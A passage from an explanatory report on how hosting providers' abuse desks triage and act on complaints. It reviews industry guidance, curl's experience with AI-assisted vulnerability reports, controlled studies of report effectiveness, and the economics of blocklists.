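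The six steps don't suit a customer who opened the account to commit fraud. M3AAWG says such customers shouldn't get their data back or any hint of what the host is about to do. The desk therefore has to decide whether the customer is a victim or a culprit before it sends the first notice. If it gets this wrong, it either gives a fraudster time to move the phishing page to another host or takes down an honest bakery's website without warning.

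Large hosts follow versions of the same procedure. AWS sends the customer the report along with any logs, and may block resources or suspend the account if it gets no answer within 24 hours. The customer can dispute the report or, in exceptional cases, ask for more time. If AWS has to suspend something, it tries to disable only the resource involved. Hetzner, a German host, sends the customer a form with a deadline, followed by an automated reminder. A member of its abuse team checks the content by hand before the company locks an IP address.

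Cloudflare protects and speeds up many websites that other companies host. It forwards reports to the website's owner and asks for a reply within 24 hours. If the owner has no working abuse contact, Cloudflare sends the report to the hosting provider.

These procedures can be hard on customers who have done nothing wrong. In a comment posted below AWS's instructions, one customer complained that the process didn't help with false spam reports that had interrupted a business. Another described getting generic answers for months. These two comments, from about three years ago, don't show how often this happens, but they do show why the desk should confirm a complaint before acting on it, especially since anyone can forge one.

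Customers must also provide evidence to have a suspension lifted. Another German host, netcup, asks for a detailed list of what the customer did to clean up and secure the system. It warns that a message like "Problem solved, please reactivate" is not enough.

### Which complaints come first

Abuse desks rarely have time for every complaint, so the order in which they take them matters a great deal. Most of MAAWG's members used roughly this one:

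1. Threats to life, such as a bomb threat or signs that someone is about to abduct a child
2. Requests from law enforcement
3. Requests from the company's own legal department, for instance to identify a customer in a lawsuit
4. Malicious activity, such as phishing, malware and DDoS attacks
5. Spam
6. Port scans

The first four categories had relatively few cases, so desks spent most of their time on spam. Members knew that a port scan might come before an attack, but most thought their time was better spent elsewhere.

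M3AAWG's advice for hosts uses five levels:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Critical | Child exploitation, offensive or harmful content, theft of the company's own data |
| High | DDoS attacks, servers that control botnets |
| Medium | Phishing pages, malware, password guessing |
| Low | Spam, websites that spam advertises |
| Very low | Port scans, defaced web pages, comment spam |

A desk can depart from the table. For example, a massive spam campaign may be more urgent than a dormant botnet's control server. The desk should also consider who sent the report and how much the abuse could damage the host's reputation.

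Abuse desks in North America tend to give copyright complaints high or medium priority, because a host's safe harbor depends on how it handles them. Desks in Europe may rank them lower. The ranking therefore partly reflects the risk to the host rather than the harm to the complainant.

The clinic with 400 false bookings would do badly under this system. Its complaint isn't on either list, and the closest match is probably comment spam, junk that people or programs post through a website's forms. A desk that followed the table strictly would handle every spam complaint before the clinic's, and a desk that never clears its queue might never reach it.

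### What the complainant hears

MAAWG's members were evenly split on automatic acknowledgements. At least half of those in favour liked using them to teach people what evidence to send. Others said a tracking number made it easier to follow up, and that people who knew their complaint had arrived were less likely to call or send it again. About half of the opponents would accept one acknowledgement per person per day. Some saw no need for any exchange with complainants.

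In its 2015 advice for hosts, M3AAWG recommends acknowledging each individual complaint with a ticket number and a copy of the complaint, so that someone who has sent several can tell them apart. People who send reports in bulk can use a "quiet" address that doesn't reply. According to M3AAWG, most complaints need no further answer, but a takedown request or a high-profile case should get a second message once the desk has resolved it.

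AWS offers a little more. According to its *Abuse reporting FAQs*, a complainant gets an automated confirmation, status updates when there are any, and an email when the case is resolved. AWS doesn't say how long resolution will take, and it asks complainants not to report the same problem again while they wait.

AWS treats people who report security flaws in its own products better. *Vulnerability Reporting* promises them a reply from a person within 24 hours and monthly check-ins after that. So a company can make such promises to outsiders, at least when the problem is its own and it has fewer reports to answer.

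The deadlines that AWS and Cloudflare publish apply to their customers, not to their own staff. One German host, however, says in *Abuse and complaint reporting* that it aims to resolve each report within five business days and will tell the complainant if it needs longer. The two-hour target that netcup publishes is for customers who want their service back, and its abuse staff work only from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays. A customer who writes on Friday evening has to wait until Monday or call an emergency line that costs €40 per 15 minutes.

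Sometimes an abuse desk asks for the complainant's consent before it will handle a report. In April 2019, Ronald Guilmette used Hetzner's abuse address and then its web form to report a spammer on its network who was demanding bitcoin. According to Guilmette (2019) in *AS24940 Hetzner*, an automated message said that Hetzner would set his report aside until he let the company forward it to its customer, who was the spammer. Data protection law may explain why Hetzner asked for consent, and forwarding is sensible when the customer is a legitimate business that has been hacked. But Guilmette had to choose between giving his report to an extortionist and having nobody read it. This is one man's account, and Hetzner may have changed its procedure since.

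### Trusted reporters

About two-thirds of MAAWG's members thought the best way to alert abuse desks to serious problems was to give trusted reporters, such as other internet providers and the police, a special contact. The remaining third preferred separate mailboxes known only to law enforcement. Private contact lists go out of date as people change jobs, so MAAWG kept a shared database that let members send a message without seeing who would receive it.

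Two members also suggested filters for US government addresses or words like "police" and "litigation". These might catch an urgent message from someone who doesn't know the right contact, but they would also prioritize complaints from anyone who had learned to include the word "police".

M3AAWG later recommended a priority lane for anyone who sends high-quality reports, such as a contact at a widely used blocklist. A spam complaint from the blocklist should still wait if there is a DDoS attack to deal with. M3AAWG also mentioned a plan for a "reporter reputation", which would raise the priority of reports from known organisations such as Spamhaus, a blocklist publisher, and lower it for unknown senders.

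Hosts rarely say how quickly they act on trusted reports, but Amazon does in its transparency report on child sexual abuse material for 2024. Specialist hotlines sent the company 752 reports that year, and it acted on them in an average of 2.6 days. When reports involved AWS customers, the customers resolved 87% of the cases without further intervention. These reports came from experts and concerned the most serious kind of content, so an ordinary complaint from a stranger could easily take longer.

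### Staff and money

Abuse desk work is thankless, and MAAWG's members thought managers should praise their abuse staff and back them up when an angry customer challenges a decision. They advised moving people between tasks to keep them from going stale. By a wide margin, members saw careless disclosure of customers' private information as the biggest pitfall for abuse staff. Some also named failing to enforce the rules because of pressure from salespeople.

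Some of their practices were meant to save time. When a sender asked for a block on its mail to be lifted, the overwhelming majority of desks agreed without investigating. An investigation takes time and judgment, and if the sender hadn't fixed the problem, the block would soon return. A few members wanted to keep a history of each sender's requests and respond more slowly each time.

Most members recommended seeking a larger budget by showing managers how much revenue the company loses through abuse. The figures could include the cost of storing and carrying the extra mail, the support calls, and the customers who leave because other networks block their email. Members also suggested showing how complaints relate to blocklistings and, half-seriously, making the chief executive work through the abuse queue for a week.

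Abuse desks still seem to need this kind of argument. At a 2023 M3AAWG meeting, speakers from Mimecast, Iterable and Comcast advised staff to quantify the risk of doing nothing, including legal trouble, lost revenue and employees who quit. They warned that some of the data might not exist and that the desk would compete with other teams for resources.

### When a report costs almost nothing to send

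Reports that take little effort to send can overwhelm a desk even if nobody means any harm. A home firewall that reports every connection attempt could easily send 1,000 reports overnight. If each one took five minutes to check, an employee would need 83 hours, or about two working weeks, to check them all. Genuity's desk had received many such reports.

Some overload comes from accurate reports. A phishing campaign can produce hundreds of complaints about one page, and software can group them only if they give the page's address in a form it recognises. Other complaints lack the time or the source address, so the desk has to ask the sender for it or drop the complaint.

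Language models have made it easy to write long, convincing reports. No abuse desk seems to have published figures on how this has affected it, but there is good evidence from vulnerability reports, which tell a software project about a security flaw in its code. Unlike an abuse complaint, a vulnerability report doesn't ask anyone to restrain a customer, and the project can check the claim against its own code. But a stranger can send either kind of report for free, and the recipient has to investigate before knowing whether it was worth reading.

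The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* that it has perhaps 30 billion installations. In 2019 curl began paying rewards for vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports. This worked well for several years and brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000. More than 15% of reports used to be correct, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%.

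*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk in which Stenberg described one of the bad reports, which arrived in May 2025. Its technical evidence looked credible, but the report named a function that curl doesn't have, and the output from a debugging tool was fake. Stenberg admitted that he had spent far too long on it.

He tried several remedies. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He shamed them in public, which helped only a little. At the end of January 2026 he stopped paying rewards and moved the reports to GitHub, the site that hosts curl's code. Reports dropped substantially, but GitHub made it hard for the team to label bad reports, block their senders or discuss a report privately. In March curl returned to HackerOne,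 still without rewards.

Then the reports improved. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April about 15% to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities again, and more of the rest identified ordinary bugs. He believed that almost all of the reports involved AI. Asked online what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". curl had in fact just dropped its rewards, which may have driven away some of the worst reporters. But that can't explain why people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend.

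Better reports did not reduce the workload. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, about twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was spending nearly all his time on them and worried about his team's health. He only has to disprove a false report, but for a real flaw he has to write a fix, find out when the flaw entered the code and publish an explanation. Several people using similar tools can also send detailed reports of the same flaw.

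This is probably the most useful part of curl's experience for abuse desks. Filtering out false complaints saves staff time, but for each true complaint they still have to find the customer, send a notice and check the result. If AI also makes true complaints easier to write, a desk with a perfect filter can still fall behind.

### What the remedies cost honest newcomers

curl eventually closed its doors for a month. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, announced that the project would handle no vulnerability reports in July, except for customers with paid support contracts. The maintainers felt relieved within days, and only one person seems to have ignored the notice and emailed him a report. No emergency came up during the break. But when Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, looked back in August, he didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited or how many reports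 people had been saving up. An abuse desk could hardly do the same, because a phishing page keeps collecting passwords while the desk is closed.

Less drastic remedies also have a drawback. As Stenberg said in the talk that Brockmeier covered, every way to limit reports makes it harder to submit one.

Throttling limits how many reports one sender can submit. It wouldn't affect the retired teacher, who has only one complaint, but it could stop a security company from reporting 500 infected machines it has just found. AWS handles such cases more gently by accepting a single file that lists many IP addresses with times and log entries. Stenberg also wanted the option to require a minimum account age. That would slow down people who return after a ban, but it would also turn away anyone who opened an account to report a problem they had just found.

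Requiring evidence makes complaints easier for the desk to check. For a network attack, AWS asks for the source and target addresses, ports, protocols, times, time zone and log extracts. A network administrator can copy most of this from a log, but a receptionist at a clinic may not understand much of it. The requirement may keep her from complaining without stopping a dishonest reporter who invents a log.

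Ranking reports by the reporter's reputation favours people who have been right before. Stenberg thinks curl may need a system that considers how reporters have behaved toward other projects. That would be fair to an experienced researcher who is new to curl, but someone reporting for the first time would have no record anywhere. If a desk puts unknown senders last and never reaches the end of the queue, those senders can't build a record. The desk could avoid this by reading a random sample of their reports each day.

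A fee would discourage careless reports. One reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per report and paying $20 if the report was right. Stenberg had already decided against a fee for the time being, because international payments and refunds would create more work and some people with real findings wouldn't pay. A fee would be even harder to defend for abuse complaints, since the victim would be paying to ask a company to control its own customer.

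The easiest remedy for newcomers is to collect the evidence for them. Most of MAAWG's members had found that a "report spam" button worked much better than teaching people to send full email headers. The button works because the mailbox provider already has the message. For a port scan or a false booking, the complainant usually has the only copy of the log, and someone has to know where to find it.

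## Do abuse reports lead to action?

A detailed report about a hacked website makes it more likely that someone will clean the site up. In the two best experiments, sites that researchers had reported were usually about 20 percentage points more likely to be clean after 16 days. There is much less evidence about other kinds of complaint, and most of it comes from studies without a control group. Some operators ignore nearly every report. One hosting company with a bad reputation forwarded fewer than 3% of the reports it received.

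### What would have happened anyway

StopBadware, a non-profit organisation that fights malware, reported malicious web pages from a list the public contributed to. It claimed that 67% of them came down or became clean, according to Dark Reading's *StopBadware Releases Best Practices for Reporting Malicious URLs*. Some would have done so without a report. Owners notice some attacks immediately, such as defacement of their site (Hennig, Veit and colleagues, 2025). Another victim may have complained to the host, or the attacker may have moved on. To measure the effect of reporting, researchers need a control group of similar sites that they don't report.

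Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, ran an experiment with malware reports submitted to StopBadware over two months in autumn 2011. They sent notices about some of the reported sites and none about the rest. Some notices were detailed, and others gave only a minimal description of the malware.

| | Clean after 1 day | Clean after 16 days |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed notice | 32% | 62% |
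| No notice | 13% | 45% |

So about 45 of every 100 sites that received a detailed notice would have been clean after 16 days anyway, and the notice accounts for roughly 17 more. The sites behind StopBadware's 67% came from the same public list, so its reports probably didn't cause most of that success either.

The gap between the two groups was already 19 points after one day and didn't grow after that, which suggests that a notice usually has its effect within a day if it has one at all.

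The minimal notices were about as effective as sending no notice, which supports abuse desks that insist on evidence. The first notice made a difference, but a second notice from another source had no further effect.

### The routes a report can take

A control group is useful only if nobody else is reporting the same sites, and many people might be. *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* (Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues, 2017) reviews more than 50 studies and models who reports to whom.

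In the case of the bakery whose hacked website contained a fake bank login page, the bank might add the page's address to a shared list. A company that specialises in removing such pages could then read the list and write to the bakery or, more often, to its hosting provider. A browser maker that uses the list can also warn people before they open the page, which protects them but leaves the page online.

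Reporters often prefer to write to the hosting provider because the site's owner may be impossible to reach or may not know how to clean up a hacked site. If criminals set up the site themselves, the reporter can go to the registrar that sold them the domain. If the hosting provider is the problem, the reporter can try the company that supplies its connection.

Because there are so many ways to report abuse, researchers can't easily tell whether someone else has already reported a site in their control group. If someone has, the experiment will make reports look less effective than they are. Checking the public blocklists would not solve this problem, because they barely overlap. Jhaveri and colleagues cite a comparison of 25 commonly used blocklists in which more than 99% of entries appeared on only one.

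### One report from three senders

*Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* (Çetin, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2016) reduced this problem by using a private source. A volunteer gave the researchers a daily list of websites hacked by Asprox, a criminal network that used the sites to spread malware and send visitors to scams. Nobody else had received the list, and nobody had sent notices based on it.

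They wanted to know whether abuse desks pay more attention to a reputable sender. The experiment worked as follows:

1. From 7,013 infected addresses they drew a random sample each day, which came to 486 sites in all.
2. A random number generator assigned about half the sites to a control group. It divided the rest among three senders: an unknown individual with a Gmail address, Delft University of Technology, and StopBadware.
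3. Each sender emailed the same report to the hosting provider and the site's owner. It gave the malicious address, the IP address, the time of detection and a description of the malware. Only the sender's address and a link to advice on cleaning up differed.
4. The researchers checked each site for 16 days.

The last step was hard because Asprox hid its malicious content. In the first round, in December 2014, an infected site recorded each visitor's IP address and showed an error message on the next visit, so the researchers kept changing their address. In the second round, which began in January 2015, the malicious content usually appeared only to someone who followed the exact link from a phishing email. When it was unclear whether a site was clean, the researchers generally counted it as infected.

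| Sender | Sites, December | Clean after 16 days | Sites, January | Clean after 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 17 | 35% | 229 | 26% |
| Individual | 23 | 70% | 57 | 49% |
| University | 17 | 65% | 61 | 44% |
| StopBadware | 20 | 81% | 62 | 48% |

Reports clearly helped in both rounds. In January, a reported infected site was about 2.3 to 2.5 times as likely as an unreported one to become clean on any given day.

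The sender of the report made no significant difference. StopBadware seems to have done better in December, but that lead is based on a handful of sites. In January, when the groups were larger, the Gmail account did as well as StopBadware. The researchers had calculated that they needed 80 sites per sender, and they reached that number only by combining the two rounds.

This is good news for individuals who can write a detailed report. Reputation may still matter, as Çetin and colleagues stress, because they tested only the name on an email. None of the three accounts had a record of accurate reports or a personal contact at the host, and none threatened consequences. A trusted reporter usually has at least one of these advantages.

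The experiment also can't confirm that detail matters, because every report was detailed. Çetin and colleagues had read Vasek and Moore's results and saw no point in sending minimal reports.

Every group did worse in January, including the control group. On Hetzner's network, for example, all five infected sites in the December sample became clean, but only three of the 15 in the January sample did. The most likely reason for the decline is that the infections had become harder to see. A staff member who opens the reported address and sees an error message may reasonably conclude that the problem has gone. For this kind of abuse, a reporter should probably explain how to reproduce the problem as well as where it is.

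### Bounces, silence and advice

Of the 240 reports that Çetin and colleagues sent to site owners, 173 bounced, mostly because the domain had no abuse@ mailbox. Only one report to a hosting provider bounced. Hosts therefore probably did most of the extra cleaning, but the experiment can't prove this because each report went to both parties.

The researchers wrote to 480 contacts and heard from 89, and only 11 of the replies clearly came from a person. Among sites whose hosting provider never answered, 48% were clean after 16 days, well above the control group's rate in either round. These figures suggest that the lack of a reply is poor evidence of inaction, although DiPace's complainants at Genuity assumed that the abuse desk had done nothing because they heard nothing.

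Within four days, 64% of the sites whose contacts replied personally were clean, compared with 43% for automated replies and 29% for no reply. Çetin and colleagues suggest that personal contact may help. The cleanup may also have prompted the reply, since some people wrote to say that they had already fixed the problem.

The advice page mostly failed. About 9% of hosts and 7% of owners opened it, and the owners who did cleaned up their sites no faster than the others. The study's abstract describes hosts who read the advice as "much more likely" to remove the infection, but the difference over the 16 days was not significant in the paper's own test. With only 13 visits from hosts, it is unclear whether the advice helped or diligent hosts were simply more likely to click.

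Results varied much more between hosts than between senders. All 14 infected sites in the sample hosted by InMotion, an American company, became clean, compared with about a fifth of the 38 hosted by OVH, a French company. These samples are small and include sites that nobody reported, but a complainant's chances evidently depend heavily on which company hosts the attacker.

### Hosts that act on false reports

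Çetin and colleagues summarise a 2013 study in which Canali, Balzarotti and Francillon set up vulnerable websites with commercial hosts, hacked the sites themselves, waited 25 days and then reported them. About half the hosts took action, usually by suspending access.

Because the researchers were also the customers, they knew what each host did and that no owner was quietly fixing the site. The long wait makes it unlikely that many hosts acted by coincidence. But the design only shows how hosts treat a small new customer. Hosts may be slower to suspend one who has paid them for years.

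The researchers also reported sites that had done nothing wrong, and three of the 22 hosts (about one in seven) suspended an account anyway. With so few hosts, the true share could be quite different. Counting only suspensions would give the best score to a host that suspends every reported account.

False reports can be accidental. Jhaveri and colleagues mention a study in which automated copyright enforcement sent takedown requests to printers. Correct reports can also lead to the wrong remedy when many customers share a server or a domain. After a large 2014 operation against criminal networks, one provider reported that about 1.8 million of its customers were still offline.

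### Inside one hosting company

All of these studies observed hosts from outside. In 2020 Dutch investigators raided a hosting company that had been on lists of the worst hosts for about a decade, and copied its records. In *Tickets to Hide*, Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2026) used those records to follow 1.3 million abuse reports from August 2011 to September 2020. They don't name the company, which was still in business in 2025.

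For each report, the researchers looked for a message from the company to the customer responsible, and they found one for 2.6% of reports. This is partly because three quarters of the reports were about copyright or trademarks, and the company ignored almost all of those. Among the other reports, the share was 9.7%.

| Kind of abuse | Reports | Reports passed on | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
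| Child sexual abuse material and other harmful content | 9,247 | 45.6% | 0 hours |
| Spam | 40,118 | 19.0% | 34 hours |
| Botnet control servers and DDoS attacks | 9,480 | 11.1% | 28 hours |
| Malware, phishing and password guessing | 146,572 | 8.6% | 68 hours |
| Port scans and comment spam | 68,546 | 3.9% | 47 hours |
| Copyright and trademarks | 1,000,730 | 0.4% | 124 hours |

The delay covers only reports that the company passed on. M3AAWG ranks phishing above spam, but this company did the opposite.

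The company's response depended heavily on who sent the report. It passed on 72% of phishing reports from Netcraft, a firm that checks phishing pages and gets them removed, and 60% of spam reports from Spamhaus, the blocklist publisher. It rarely acted on the at least 57,562 reports from Fail2Ban, a free program that blocks an address after several failed logins and can email a complaint automatically. The operator of one honeypot sent 30,467 reports about comment spam and got no response.

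Several of these percentages are less precise than they look. When the company wrote to a customer about an IP address, Bijmans and colleagues counted the message as a response to earlier reports about that address from the previous two weeks. Under this generous rule, one message counted as a response to 1,575 spam reports. Some messages may also have been prompted by the company's own monitoring, which detected large DDoS attacks, rather than by a report.

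The 45.6% figure for child sexual abuse material may be too high for another reason. The company set up a website for these reports and acted on 94% of those that arrived through it. CyberTip, a Canadian hotline, kept sending emails and received more than 38,000 automatic replies directing it to the website, about four times the number of reports counted in the whole category. Some of the emails may have been reminders, but many seem to be missing from the count, perhaps because staff deleted them. If they were separate reports, the company passed on a far smaller share than 45.6%.

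It is also unclear how much abuse stopped. The company rarely did more than send the customer a message, which the customer could ignore. Bijmans and colleagues found that the company terminated only four customers for abuse, all for DDoS attacks. One reseller, a customer that rented out the company's servers to others, drew more than 18,000 reports and kept its account.

### Does the sender matter or not?

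The findings of the two Delft studies seem to conflict. In the 2016 experiment, reports from a Gmail account were about as effective as reports from StopBadware, but at the Dutch host, whether anyone read a complaint often depended on its source.

Part of the explanation is that Çetin and colleagues gave every sender the same report. The Dutch host received both carefully checked reports from Netcraft and automatic emails from Fail2Ban, so it could have been responding to better evidence. Its treatment of copyright complaints suggests that the sender's name mattered too. Cloudflare forwarded the host more than 30,000 of these from various complainants. The host followed up those that came from BREIN, a Dutch anti-piracy organisation, and ignored others.

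The two studies also looked at different kinds of host. Çetin and colleagues sampled sites across many providers, most of which presumably had no objection to removing malware from a customer's hacked site. The company that Bijmans and colleagues studied did as little as it could, and acted mainly when someone could hurt its business. A respected sender's name may matter much more at a reluctant host like this than at a cooperative one, where evidence is enough. That would explain why the results differ, but nobody has tested it by sending identical reports to both kinds of host.

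The 2026 study adds to the earlier findings but doesn't overturn them. Bijmans and colleagues are rightly "very reluctant to generalize" from one company. The study is mainly useful as a warning that an average across many hosts can hide one that ignores nearly all abuse reports.

### Warnings, quarantine and publicity

Some warnings request action, as an email does, and also penalize the recipient until they act. Google, for instance, marks hacked sites in its search results and can show a full-page warning in the browser. *Remedying Web Hijacking* (2016), a study of sites flagged by Google, points out that keeping visitors away does not clean the site, which stays infected until the owner notices.

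According to The Register (2016), 43.4% of sites in the study were cleaned up when Google used only the search warning. The share rose to 54.6% when Google added the browser warning and an email to the contact in the domain's public record, and was over 75% when it contacted the site's manager directly.

The last figure probably overstates the effect of direct contact. Site owners who have registered for Google's website tools are easy for Google to reach and are likely to be more attentive than other owners. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the email from that of the browser warning, which gives owners a strong reason to act because it drives away visitors.

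Internet providers can go further and put an infected customer in a "walled garden", which restricts the connection and shows a page explaining the problem. This also keeps criminals from sending new commands to the infected machine. Jhaveri and colleagues note that a walled garden costs more than a notice alone, both in equipment and in support calls.

In an experiment with the Dutch internet provider KPN, some customers with malware on their internet-connected devices received only an email. Others were quarantined and saw either KPN's usual page or a new one that explained each step clearly and avoided technical terms. The new page shortened infections significantly, but the emails and the usual page produced no measurable improvement over a control group.

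This result is useful to abuse desks because it shows that even a severe measure can fail if the customer doesn't know what to do next. The experiment also covers a later stage than the others, testing whether the customer could act once the provider had decided to.

Publicity may also help. In an earlier comparison by some of the same Delft researchers, control servers for ZeuS, a malware family, disappeared 2.8 times as fast when their addresses were on a public list as when they were on a private one. The two lists contained different servers, so something other than publicity could explain the difference. In another study, researchers published rankings of networks by the spam they sent and withheld the results for a comparison group. Spam fell by 15.9% in the publicly ranked networks.

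### Notices about weaknesses

Researchers have also sent large numbers of vulnerability notices, which warn operators about flaws in their machines that attackers could use. Çetin and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment on Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. Durumeric and colleagues found 4,648 contacts responsible for 162,805 vulnerable machines and emailed some of them a link to detailed instructions. Of those emailed, 39.5% fixed the flaw, compared with 26.8% of the control group.

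A campaign against a different weakness looks far more successful. Some time servers would answer a small request with a much larger reply, which attackers could direct at a victim. Kührer and colleagues gave lists of these servers to emergency response teams, Shadowserver and equipment makers, and the response teams published instructions. Within three months the number of vulnerable servers had fallen by 92%, from 1.6 million. There was no control group, so nobody knows how much of the fall the campaign caused. Çetin and colleagues think the result may show that well-known intermediaries help.

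These results don't carry over directly to abuse complaints, which mostly benefit a stranger rather than the recipient. Since 60% of contacts took no action even when a vulnerability notice offered them free help, there is little reason to expect a better response to an unwelcome complaint. On the other hand, an abuse desk exists to read complaints and can switch off a customer's service, whereas the recipient of a vulnerability notice may have no routine for handling it.

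### What counts as action

The controlled studies all found that reports can help, but also that much of the apparent success would have happened without them. Their percentages can't be ranked against each other because each study counted something different.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Without a report | With a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasek and Moore | Sites clean after 16 days | 45% | 62% |
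| Çetin and colleagues, January | Sites clean after 16 days | 26% | 44–49% |
| Canali and colleagues | Hosts that took action | Not measured | About 50% |
| Bijmans and colleagues | Reports passed to the customer | Not measured | 2.6% |
| Durumeric and colleagues | Contacts that fixed the flaw | 26.8% | 39.5% |

Studies also differ in what they count as "clean". Çetin and colleagues did not study whether hackers later broke into the same sites again, which happens often if the owner doesn't repair the original flaw. Vasek, Weeden and Moore (2016), in *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers*, examined malware reports that StopBadware sent to 41 web hosts. These hosts had asked for the data, so they were probably keener than most to clean up. Under the stricter test described in the study's slides, *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting*,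 a page counted as clean only if it left Google's blocklist and stayed off it for three weeks.

Average removal times can also mislead. In a study of phishing pages that Jhaveri and colleagues cite, hosts removed most pages quickly, but a few stayed online for a very long time. A typical victim's complaint might succeed within a day while those few pages kept collecting passwords.

The controlled experiments also cover a narrow range of harms, mostly hacked websites and infected or vulnerable machines. In these cases, the customer is usually a victim and has a reason to cooperate. None of the experiments tests complaints about customers who mean to cause harm. Virginia Tech's randomised experiment may eventually broaden the evidence.

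A customer who means harm can also move to another provider. In 2008, the companies that connected McColo, a host popular with criminals, to the internet cut it off after its activities drew public attention. Spam fell significantly, but the spammers soon found other hosts.

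## Why do some operators respond and others neglect complaints?

Operators tend to act on complaints when ignoring them would cost more than handling them. Ignoring them is often cheaper, because the operator pays for the work and may lose a customer, while outsiders get most of the benefit. This changes when other networks start refusing the operator's traffic, because that also hurts its well-behaved customers, who call to complain.

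### What it costs to act

An infected home computer can send spam to thousands of strangers while adding almost nothing to its internet provider's costs. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. In 2007 a British parliamentary committee concluded that internet providers had no incentive to disconnect infected machines, because the disconnected customers would tie up the help line.

Van Eeten and Bauer (2008), in *Economics of Malware*, a working paper for the OECD, disagreed. They had interviewed 57 professionals in six countries, and every internet provider among them described substantial efforts against malware that no law required. (Providers with good security were probably more willing to give an interview, so this may flatter the industry.)

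Providers confirmed in the interviews that phone calls are expensive. A medium-sized provider put the cost at €8 for an incoming call and €16 for an outgoing one, and others gave similar figures. One provider estimated that it spent 1–2% of its revenue on abuse handling and security-related support.

Many in the industry exaggerate only slightly when they claim that a single conversation with a customer uses up the year's profit on that customer. *Might Governments Clean-up Malware?* (Clayton, 2011) gives estimates of $20 to $50 for the cost of a support call and $60 to $67 for the yearly profit per customer.

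The following comparison is only an illustration. A broadband provider with 100,000 customers receives complaints about 200 of them in one month. Each contact with a customer costs the provider $50, and each customer brings in $60 of profit a year. The numbers of customers who call or leave are invented.

| What the provider does | What happens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on all 200 complaints | 200 contacts, and 10 customers leave | $10,600 |
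| Ignores them, and other networks block only the 200 addresses | 20 customers notice and call | $1,000 |
| Ignores them, and other networks block its mail servers | 5,000 customers call | $250,000 |

If other networks block only individual addresses, the provider saves $9,600 by doing nothing. But if ignoring complaints creates more than about a 4% chance that other networks will block its mail servers, and acting on complaints removes that risk, acting is cheaper.

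Few providers seem to make this calculation. An insider told Van Eeten and Bauer that, apart from a very few of the largest, they were "not actually examining the figures". Managers see the cost of the abuse desk immediately, while the cost of neglect is uncertain and comes later, so MAAWG's members advised abuse staff to estimate the latter for them.

### Blocklists and the customers they hurt

A blocklist is a published list of addresses or domains whose traffic other networks may refuse. Volunteers ran most of the free ones in 2008, and internet providers used them to filter incoming mail. Spamhaus, the best-known publisher, claimed that its lists protected more than 600 million inboxes.

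Fraudsters opened more than a thousand email accounts at one medium-sized provider and started sending spam. The provider's outgoing mail servers ended up on blocklists, and 30,000 customers called because their email no longer arrived. At €8 a call, that would come to €240,000, and even more complaints came from outside. The company then changed how new customers open email accounts, spent millions on equipment to monitor its network, and blocked port 25, the measure that had worked at Genuity. Blocking the port cost nothing, but approval had taken years because the business units thought it would annoy their clients.

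A blocklist's pressure on a provider depends on how much of the provider's network it lists. A security expert told Van Eeten and Bauer that listing a single customer's address has "exactly zero impact on the ISP". The address usually drops off the list once the spammer moves to another infected machine, so the provider can wait. Providers react when the list includes a whole range of addresses or their outgoing mail servers. Blocklist operators reserve the most extreme step, listing an entire network, for providers that refuse to act against spam.

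A blocklist puts pressure on a provider mainly by hurting customers who did nothing wrong. A listing that affects only the spammer is fair, but the provider can safely ignore it.

Blocklists can also harm innocent senders because some listings are mistakes and some blocklists are frauds. Word to the Wise's *SpamCannibal is dead* (2018) describes how Spamhaus found a company that copied other people's blocklists, sold access to them under new names and charged senders for removal. Senders who paid were removed from the copy but remained on the original list.

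A blocklist can even do damage when it closes. When rbl.iprange.net went offline in January 2018, its owner listed every IP address to force mail administrators to stop using it. Any mail server that still relied on the list could then reject all incoming mail. Lewis (2018) pointed out on NANOG's mailing list that the owner had not followed the tested way to shut down a blocklist.

### Refusal by large providers and neighbours

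A large mailbox provider can apply the same pressure alone. A security officer at another internet provider said that AOL and MSN used to block entire ranges of its addresses, including those of customers whose computers weren't infected. The company bought equipment that finds infected machines automatically, began contacting about 50 customers a day, and suspended those who didn't fix the problem. The business side "hated it at first" but decided that the bad publicity from losing access to AOL and MSN would be worse. Google and Yahoo now put similar pressure on bulk senders whose complaint rates are too high.

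Networks that exchange traffic can also threaten each other. One of Van Eeten and Bauer's interviewees would threaten to discard all of another provider's traffic unless it removed an abuser. "What enforces security on a service provider is threats from other service providers," this person said. Companies that sell long-distance capacity can make a stronger threat because they can write it into their contracts, as Genuity did. But carrying out the threat against a small provider would disconnect its honest customers along with the spammer.

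Threats are usually a last resort among people who know each other. Every provider in the study mentioned informal networks of security staff who help each other with urgent cases. A provider that wants fast help later has to take its contacts' complaints seriously now, and in return it usually gets more time to fix a problem before others block it.

Some European providers read complaints partly because they relied on outsiders to tell them which customers had infected machines, since their lawyers thought privacy law restricted how closely they could monitor their own networks.

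### rfc-ignorant.org

Networks usually get on blocklists for sending spam, but from 2001 or earlier, rfc-ignorant.org listed domains for not having a mailbox where people could complain. According to *Status of rfc-ignorant.org* (2012), Derek Balling, a former Yahoo administrator, ran the list, and a domain could be added if its abuse@ or postmaster@ address didn't accept mail. Other mail administrators decided what to do with mail from listed domains. SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, had rules that checked the list.

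Workbench's *I Take Abuse According to RFC 2142*, written by the operator of a free weblog host, quotes the list's policy that sites could suggest another way to receive complaints but still had to accept those sent to abuse@. Kwan proposed much the same rule for APNIC in 2026. The operator found the approach "obnoxious" but agreed that nobody can run a free weblog host without paying attention to complaints.

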